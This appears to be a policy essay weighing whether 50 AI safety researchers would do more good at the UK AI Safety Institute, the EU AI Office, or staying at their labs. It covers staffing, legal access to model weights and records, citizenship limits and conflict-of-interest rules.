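If 50 experienced safety researchers left American labs for AISI, its technical staff would grow by about half, to 150. The new hires' salaries would cost at most £7.25 million a year at the current ceiling. AISI could test more models at once, or spend longer on each. It might also learn what to ask for, because someone who had worked at Anthropic would know which internal records show that a model misbehaved in training.

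AISI would have no more right to see those records than before, so a lab that refused access would hold up the work of 150 people instead of 100. The labs would also have lost 50 people who could examine a model every day during training and persuade colleagues to fix it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have about 170 full-time safety staff, and would lose about 30% of them if all 50 came from those two companies.

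The same 50 people could matter more in Brussels, where the AI Office already has the legal right to demand weights but mostly lacks staff who know how to examine them. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With the posts planned for 2027, the two enforcement units would have about 111, so another 50 would roughly close the gap.

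Most of the 50 researchers probably couldn't take the jobs because they aren't EU citizens. If 15 were, the safety unit would grow from about 40 people to about 55, and the other 35 would need outside contracts or one of the few places for foreigners on the Scientific Panel. More staff wouldn't settle whether the research exemption covers a lab's internal tests, or stop the US government from blocking an export of weights.

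The Commission could also use British expertise without requiring anyone to move. Its rules for appointing outside experts cover independence and security but do not mention citizenship, though a particular call for experts might. A team in London could in principle test an American model using the Commission's powers. But recent contracts with a lab count against a candidate, and the Commission must consider at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, the London group with perhaps the most relevant experience, signed its agreement with OpenAI in November.
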